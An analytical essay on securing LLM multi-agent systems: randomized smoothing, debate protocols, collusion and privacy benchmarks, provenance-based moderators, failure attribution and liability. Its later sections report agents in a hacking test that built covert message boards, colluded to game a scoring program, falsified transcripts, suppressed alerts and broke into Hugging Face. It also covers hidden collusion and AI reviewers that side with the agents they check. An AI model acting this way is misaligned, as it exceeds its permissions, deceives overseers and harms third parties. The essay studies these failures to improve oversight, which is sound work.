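In July 2025, three of the nine authors and a colleague at Manchester tried to supply a guarantee themselves in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Each agent in their study holds a number between 0 and 1, representing a position or an opinion, and updates it after reading its neighbours' numbers. Under randomized smoothing, the system asks an agent for its update many times, adding a little random noise to the inputs each time. If nearly all the noisy queries lead to the same decision, a small falsehood in the inputs cannot change which decision is most likely.

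The largest falsehood that this argument covers is

radius = (σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most likely decision, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. One neighbour can then misreport its number by 0.1 without changing the decision. If two neighbours do so, the combined shift is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also takes many queries. To be 95% confident that p₁ is at least 0.9, an engineer needs 29 noisy queries that all lead to the same decision.

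Hu and colleagues tested the defence on ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents arranged in a ring, some of which sent false numbers. Without the defence, the honest agents ended up an average of 0.1251 away from where they would have been with no attackers. With it, the distance was 0.0129, about 90% less. The test compared the defence only with no defence, so readers cannot tell whether the noise helped or whether averaging repeated answers would have been enough. They also cannot calculate the radius for the experiment, because Hu and colleagues do not report the σ they used. The proof concerns the most likely decision, whereas the agents pass on an average of their answers after discarding the extremes.

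Hu and colleagues also claim that errors shrink as agents pass them on. In their formula, each agent multiplies the error by 1 − Ψ(radius/σ). With the numbers above, this factor is about 0.1, so an error would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size after three agents. They give the formula as an approximation and do not prove it.

It fails in a simple case. Suppose the true value is 0.5, an attacker steadily reports 0.6, and the next agent copies what it reads. The noisy queries return 0.6 plus random amounts that average out to zero, so the agent passes on 0.6, and so does every later agent. The error of 0.1 is within the radius, and the guarantee may well hold at every step. For example, if each agent decides whether the number is above 0.4, the attack doesn't change its decision. But keeping the decision stable doesn't reduce the error. An agent that averaged the false number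 with two true ones would cut the error to a third, with or without added noise.

Smoothing works best against intermittent falsehoods. Hu and colleagues consider attackers that send false values only with some probability at each step, and they note that a lie would have to stay consistent across repeated queries to escape detection. Many errors in language-model systems are consistent in this way. For example, the false Boeing figure that Singh and Pawar followed through a chain of agents was the same every time another agent read it.

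The agents in these tests also exchange numbers, and the proof depends on that. Adding 0.1 to a position is a small change with a clear meaning. Sentences have no equivalent, since removing the single word "not" can reverse the meaning. A version for text would need its own definition of a small change and a new proof.

### Proof by debate

Formal verification would give a stronger guarantee than any of these methods, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. But Hu and colleagues accept that verifying a whole multi-agent system is impractical, so they rely on doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024. It checks the argument for an answer rather than the model's internals.

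Suppose one debater defends an answer with an argument of 10,000 steps. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. The opponent looks for that step and points it out. The verifier then checks it without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater has a winning strategy even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater's work grows only polynomially with the size of the task (as its square or cube, for instance, but not exponentially), and the verifier checks a fixed number of steps however long the argument is.

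The proof assumes that the debaters can break the question into steps of this kind and that the verifier judges each step correctly. Where the judgements are partly random, it also assumes that small errors in their probabilities cannot change the final answer too much. Arithmetic and program code fit these assumptions fairly well, but a decision about which patient to treat first may not, because people can disagree about a single step.

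Hu et al. conclude that the protocol supports real-time use in changing multi-agent systems, which goes well beyond what the theorem shows. The theorem guarantees that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will produce a model that follows it. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from three companies often make the same mistakes. If both debaters believe the same false fact, neither will challenge the step that relies on it, and the verifier will have no reason to check it.

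## Can a moderator stop attacks and failures, and who answers for the harm?

A moderator can stop some attacks and failures if it sees the relevant messages and somebody acts on its warnings. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Two weeks earlier, an alarm had led staff to an earlier run of the same test, and they had let that run continue. Good records help investigators work out how such harm happened, but they do not settle who is legally responsible.

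### Threats that arise during a run

Agents may collude at the expense of the system's purpose. Hu and colleagues cite simulated markets in which language-model agents, playing competing firms, divided the market among themselves without being told to. Outsiders can also threaten the system with planted documents, jailbreaks and attacks on the network that connects the agents.

In both papers, Hu and colleagues argue that defences fixed in advance cannot keep up with a running system. Developers train models to resist bad inputs, and they filter inputs at the start, but an agent may retrieve a planted document hours later. Firewalls follow fixed rules, but agents keep opening new lines of communication. Investigators usually look for collusion in the logs afterwards, when it is too late to intervene.

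Collusion is also hard to recognise. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents cooperative jobs such as allocating software tasks. Each outcome had a known value, so they could calculate whether some agents did better than their teammates. They then gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage compared with runs that had only a public channel. Yet a language model that read the messages rated them clearly more collusive for only two of the 19.

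This may be hidden collusion, but the count alone is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move either way, 11 or more of the 19 would favour the pair about a third of the time. In one sample message, an agent only suggests that the two avoid choosing the same job. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. When they told the pair to maximise its own reward, the pair gained an advantage with 15 models. They also found agents that wrote plans to collude but then often acted normally, so a monitor has to compare agents' messages with their actions.

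The February paper mentions privacy only as one of several things to evaluate across the network. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, found that private data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the final output. An auditor who reads only the output would miss much of this. A moderator that reads and stores every message would catch more, but its archive would hold a lot of private data. Checking facts is also not enough to prevent manipulation, since Jinwei Hu and several collaborators showed in *Lying with Truths* (2026) that colluding agents can mislead another agent using only true statements.

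### From records to intervention

Hu and colleagues' remedy begins with provenance records. Suppose a hospital uses three agents to buy drugs. One finds a price on a supplier's website, another works out a budget and the third places the order. The record would link the order to the budget, the budget to the price and the price to the web page. If the page turns out to be fake, an engineer can find every decision that relied on it. Each link should also include an uncertainty estimate, and Hu and colleagues suggest randomized smoothing as one way to limit the effect of small falsehoods.

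A monitor reads the record while the agents work and adjusts its scrutiny according to risk, trust and reputation. It might approve a small order from a familiar supplier but hold a large one based on a single unknown website. In Nakamura and colleagues' hospital experiments, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, which supports watching powerful agents more closely. Reputation is a less dependable guide, because an agent that behaves well on small orders can still behave badly on a large one.

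The moderator then checks the results. In the February paper, it combines symbolic rules and formal verification with the flexibility of a language model. A rule might require two independent sources for any order above $10,000. If an order breaks the rule, the moderator could cancel it, remove the doubtful price and have the agents redo the budget. It aims to restore agreement among the agents while keeping the system running. Hu and colleagues don't specify the recovery procedure. The work they cite for it is a review of how chatbots recover from breakdowns in conversation, which are much easier to repair than a payment or a network intrusion is to reverse.

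Under the October paper's division of labour, people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. But in a large system, the AI moderator will usually have to recognise which cases are exceptional. Conformal prediction can do this for multiple-choice questions, but most of an agent's work is not multiple choice.

An AI moderator may also share the agents' errors, a risk Hu and colleagues raise about AI judges. In February they proposed that the moderator validate results with formal rules and measures instead of relying on a model's opinion. This works for anything the rules can express. A program can confirm that an order cites two sources, but it may not be able to tell whether both sources copied the same false price. The language-model part of the moderator has to judge that, and it may make the same mistake as the agents. The October paper has less on the formal rules and relies more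 on people to guard against excessive trust in the AI moderator.

### Does central checking help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offer an indirect test. They ran 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark across six benchmarks, and gave single agents and teams the same computing budget. In the independent design, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the peer design, agents debate. In the central design, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it before combining it. The hybrid design adds some direct messages between agents to the central design.

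| Design | Trace-level error amplification | Average success rate | Change on financial analysis | Change on game planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | – | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | +57% | −70.0% |
| Peer | 7.8 | 47.7% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | +73.1% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. "Trace-level error amplification" estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce during a run, so a value of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for single agents. Central teams had much lower amplification than independent ones, but on average they succeeded about as often as a single agent.

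The type of task mattered more. Financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent can study company filings while another reads the news. In the planning game, where agents craft objects in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make one object in three turns, while a central team spent effort assigning steps that didn't need separate agents.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict success. Error amplification was not a significant predictor on its own (p = 0.658), but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was (p = 0.022). This is weak evidence that amplification is unimportant, because the analysis assigns one amplification value to each design. With only five values, it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between designs, such as overhead.

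These results support checking work before combining it, but they do not show that a central checker makes a team better than one agent. The coordinator was a language model that planned the work, whereas Hu and colleagues want a moderator with formal rules. Nobody was trying to deceive the coordinator in these tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows what a moderator would face when agents work against their operator's wishes. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

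OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked.

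The agents divided up the work and developed their own rules for coordinating it. One of them gave out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. These agents had, among themselves, much of the mutual understanding that Hu and colleagues want to measure. They might have scored well on measures of agreement, like the cheating teams in Vaid's experiments.

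Investigators could reconstruct the events because they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that the attack had grown out of an earlier joint project to fool the scoring program. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened.

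Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Hu and colleagues call for reliable records but don't explain how to protect them from the agents whose actions they record.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found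 no evidence that the model lied, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. The investigation had the same weakness that Hu and colleagues identified in AI judges.

OpenAI's own technical report shows that people missed several chances to stop the agents:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the repository as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop.
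- **5 July:** After the repository crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it and shut it down. Leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

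OpenAI's monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version, which it expanded in response to the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert suggests that a warning might not have been enough.

OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity by default if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Hu and colleagues' proposal needs a similar rule, because they say that people should handle exceptions but don't specify how quickly, or what happens while those people are deciding. OpenAI is also tightening network limits and isolating risky programs more strictly. Defences fixed in advance reduce the damage when a monitor or a person makes a mistake, though they may be insufficient, as Hu and colleagues argue.

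### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a failure, engineers want to know which agent caused it and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible. The responsible step, called the decisive error, is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. At best, language models identified the agent correctly 53.5% of the time but the step only 14.2% of the time.

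A later method, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), has the model predict what would have happened if a given step had been corrected. On the same benchmark, it identified the faulty step in 47.5% of failures from automatically generated teams and 29.3% of failures from hand-built ones. That accuracy may help an engineer decide where to look first, but it is too low to settle a dispute over blame.

The definition also works better when a single wrong figure ruins a report than when many agents cause harm together. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents contributed to the harm, and others might have taken over if one had stopped, so correcting any single step might have changed nothing.

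### Who is liable?

Finding the agent that made a mistake does not determine which person or company must answer for it. Suppose a fake website leads the hospital's agents to buy a worthless drug. One company trained the model, another built the purchasing system, the hospital deployed it and a pharmacist used it. A provenance record might show which agent trusted the website. A court would also want to know whether the builder should have required a second source, whether the hospital had switched off a check, and whether the pharmacist should have noticed. Much of the blame may lie in failures to act, which a log of the agents' actions would not record.

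Hu and colleagues offer tracing but no rule for dividing liability among developer, deployer and user. Their four-stage life cycle assigns tasks to people, which could help show who neglected a duty, but they attach no legal consequences to those tasks. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems*, start from the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent who carries it out. In human organisations, an employer often has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work. A software agent cannot be sued or own property, so liability has to fall on a person or company behind it. Liability is harder to assign when one agent delegates to another company's agent, because the user may not know that the second agent exists.

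California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack avoids most of this difficulty. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

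Bonta does not have to show which of the 700 agents did what. His case concerns OpenAI's precautions, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI also developed the models, deployed them and set their tasks, so responsibility does not have to be divided among those roles. A ruling against OpenAI would give little guidance on the hospital case, where four parties could each blame the others.

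The suit also shows why access to records matters. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Hu and colleagues do not say who should hold provenance records or who may demand to see them. If only the operator can read them, investigators must rely on the party with the most to lose for their evidence.
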